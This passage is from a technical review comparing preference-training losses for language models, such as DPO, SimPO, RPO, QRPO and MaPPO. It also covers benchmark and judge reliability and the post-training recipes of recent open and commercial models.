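The study's results also cast doubt on likelihood displacement as a guide to quality. Cal-DPO raised the probability of chosen responses in the Pythia experiments, while DPO sharply lowered it, but in this study Cal-DPO scored 15.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.0% for DPO.

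In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in about 240 runs, mostly on school-level maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, he tested DPO and 19 variants with five runs each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after he corrected for multiple comparisons, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but five runs each were too few to rule out luck. The variants did not include NVIDIA's RPO or Distilled DPO.

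The ranking changed completely with model size:

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat every offline preference method at 1.5 billion parameters and lost to all of them at 7 billion. Much of this has to do with answer format. Before fine-tuning, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under scoring that required an exact format and 62.9% under lenient scoring. On harder competition problems, which the 1.5-billion-parameter models had not trained on, the spread between methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5.

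Li's experiments control the code and data more closely than the hyperparameter tuning. He appears to have used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO, far below the range its developers recommend. This may explain some of SimPO's poor results on small models.

### Why other papers report gains

Viano and colleagues found that RDPO usually beat DPO, and the papers introducing QRPO and cardinal DPO also reported improvements. These findings can be consistent with NVIDIA's, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect how much a reward gap can help.

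How much methods that use the reward gap improve on DPO depends partly on the quality of the pairs. In practice, annotators are most likely to mislabel near-ties, and these methods usually give near-ties less influence relative to clear wins. Kim and colleagues found that simply dropping near-ties gave DPO most of MMPO's advantage on noisy Reddit data. Sun and colleagues' labels contained no errors, which removes this benefit. Their chosen response was also always the best in its group, which gives DPO much of what a developer would want from the scores, since Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

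But this can't explain everything. Lan and colleagues trained MaPPO on the best and worst of eight responses, which should leave few near-ties, and still reported large gains over DPO.

The amount of data may matter too. With 120,000 pairs, plain preference labels may already provide most of the information that reward gaps would add. ODPO's advantage over DPO in reducing toxicity had mostly disappeared by 10,000 pairs.

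Tuning can produce larger differences than these papers report. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with several values of $\beta$. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.2% at $\beta = 0.01$, 10.4% at 0.05 and 8.7% at the common default of 0.1. A new method could therefore beat default DPO by ten points on this model without using reward gaps at all. The RDPO experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout. The QRPO results are more convincing because Matrenok and colleagues gave each method the same tuning budget.

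The scale of the rewards also affects the comparison with DPO. Scores from NVIDIA's judge differ very little, and even online RPO raised the 8B model's average by less than 0.4 points. A reward gap of 0.2 gives a soft label of 0.55 at $\eta = 1$ but 0.88 at $\eta = 10$, and at the largest $\eta$ that Sun and colleagues tried, RPO is practically the same as DPO. This partly explains why the two methods give similar results. Ratings from 1 to 10 with $\eta = 1$ allow them to differ much more.

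Finally, gains from a better scorer can be mistaken for gains from a better loss. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with DPO on the same 80,000 prompts and responses, changing only the source of the labels. The Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3% before training to 51.9% with GPT-4o's labels, and to 53.8% and 55.4% with labels from two reward models that reason before they judge. The error margins overlap, but the 3.5-point spread between label sources is as large as many reported differences between losses. *RePO* (2025) attributes a significant improvement to ranking responses with a stronger reward model. MaPPO's gain over DPO also depended heavily on which reward model supplied the scores.

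Poor scores can do the reverse. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) introduces a method that normalises the rewards for each prompt. It tolerated moderate noise, but severe errors in the scores made training less stable and the results worse. (The paper calls its method RPO, but it is unrelated to NVIDIA's.)

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Sun and colleagues also checked whether MT-Bench could detect differences between training runs. They trained the 8B model with DPO on two datasets, one of real user prompts and one of synthetic prompts. The true judge's average reward and win rate rose clearly during training, and on held-out real user prompts, both were higher for the model trained on real prompts. MT-Bench scores, graded by Mistral Large 2, fluctuated so much that they showed hardly anything. The benchmark has only 80 questions, so MMPO's lead of 0.13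 points over DPO and InfoNCA's lead of 0.29 are weak evidence.

Arena-Hard has a different problem, because OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as its original judge. Qu, Han and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to re-evaluate models that SimPO's developers had released, all trained from the same Llama 3 8B SFT model. All eight preference-trained models scored below the SFT model on both versions of the benchmark. The table shows the SFT model and four of the eight.

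| Model | First version | Second version, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| IPO | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| KTO | 10.3 | 0.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2, Qu, Han and colleagues found that the same four methods all beat SFT, with DPO at 19.2% and SFT at 6.8%.

One explanation is that preference training taught these models to write answers that judges from the GPT-4 generation rate highly, and that a newer judge rates those answers lower. But the reversal comes mostly from the SFT model's unusually high score. Gorbatovski and colleagues used nearly the same training data with Llama 3.1 8B, and their DPO model scored 19.0% on Arena-Hard, close to the 16.3% here. Their SFT model scored only 2.6%, a tenth of the 26.4% in the re-evaluation. The new judge may rate the SFT model's plainer answers more highly, or something else about the evaluation may have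 changed. Until someone repeats the test with other SFT models, the re-evaluation is better evidence that Arena-Hard scores depend on the judge than that preference training makes models worse.

The judge may also be related to the model that produced the rewards. GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's ratings, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. Lambert notes that models like GPT-4 tend to prefer long responses and text that resembles their own. A policy trained on GPT-4's ratings can learn these preferences and then score higher because of them. This helps any method that trains on the ratings, but it may most help methods that use the size of the gap between ratings, because they copy the scorer's preferences in more detail than DPO does.

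In its experiments, NVIDIA deliberately used the same model to provide the rewards and judge the responses. This setup is suitable for measuring how well a method optimises a reward, but it can't show whether the responses became more useful to people. It also makes the tie between RPO and DPO more surprising, because the test should have favoured RPO, which had access to the judge's exact scores.

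Human raters preferred MaPPO's responses to DPO's more often than GPT-4.1 did, so a bias shared by AI models doesn't explain MaPPO's advantage. Few of the other experiments include human evaluation.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li's ranking reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion, so a ranking found at one size may not hold at another. Results for larger models are scarce and mixed. DPO slightly outperformed RPO in NVIDIA's single runs at 70B, while the developers of Apertus found that a reward-aware method outperformed DPO only at 70B.

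### What developers use

Apertus is a family of open models from a Swiss research initiative, and it provides the clearest recent example of an offline reward-aware loss in a full training recipe. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers chose QRPO after SFT because it uses absolute scores without the cost of online reinforcement learning. Training went as follows:

1. The SFT model wrote ten responses to each prompt, which served both as training data and as the reference set for the quantiles. Stronger models supplied further responses.
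2. For most topics, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the responses. For controversial ones, Qwen3 32B rated them from 1 to 9 on how well they followed a charter of principles based on Swiss constitutional values.
3. The developers selected responses that were close to the best or the worst for each prompt, then trained on them with a version of QRPO that divides $\beta$ by the response's length.

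The resulting $\beta$ averaged about 0.03. At that value, a response should gain probability only if it ranks above roughly 90% of the reference responses. In tests before the final run, QRPO and DPO gave similar results for the 8B model, and QRPO did better for the 70B model. Dividing by length helped both.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a different training method for the next version of the model. It uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from programs that check the output, followed by online DPO, in which an AI judge scores the responses. The 70B model went through offline DPO first.

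To separate the effects of these stages, the developers applied them to the same 8B SFT model and tested how well it followed instructions:

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on IFEval, although its judge didn't use the programs that check whether responses follow the instructions. Offline DPO made no difference to IFEval scores. Fresh responses mattered a great deal, as in NVIDIA's experiments. The comparison doesn't include QRPO, so it doesn't show whether a reward-aware loss would have narrowed the gap between offline and online training.

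Other recent recipes use online training when a program can check the answers. JetBrains trained its Mellum 2 models with SFT and then a variant of GRPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt had a reliable automatic check, so JetBrains didn't need a learned reward model, whose errors could dominate training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning.

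Offline training now uses scores mainly to select examples. To build R1, DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning, then generated responses with the trained model and filtered them into an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models. Preference pairs also remain common in open recipes. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, were trained on pairs in which the chosen response came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The difference in model size creates the contrast, so nobody has to score the responses.

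Lambert describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a newer approach, as popular but far from universal in 2026. Developers first train specialist models in areas such as coding and maths, using SFT and extensive reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Kimi K3's developers used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4's used more than ten. As in the token-level methods, the student gets a detailed signal for every token, but on text it has just written.

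NVIDIA's models have followed the same trend. The company used RPO for Nemotron-4 340B in 2024 and leave-one-out REINFORCE for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct later that year. Its more recent Nemotron 3 Ultra combines more than ten specialist models through two consecutive phases of on-policy distillation.
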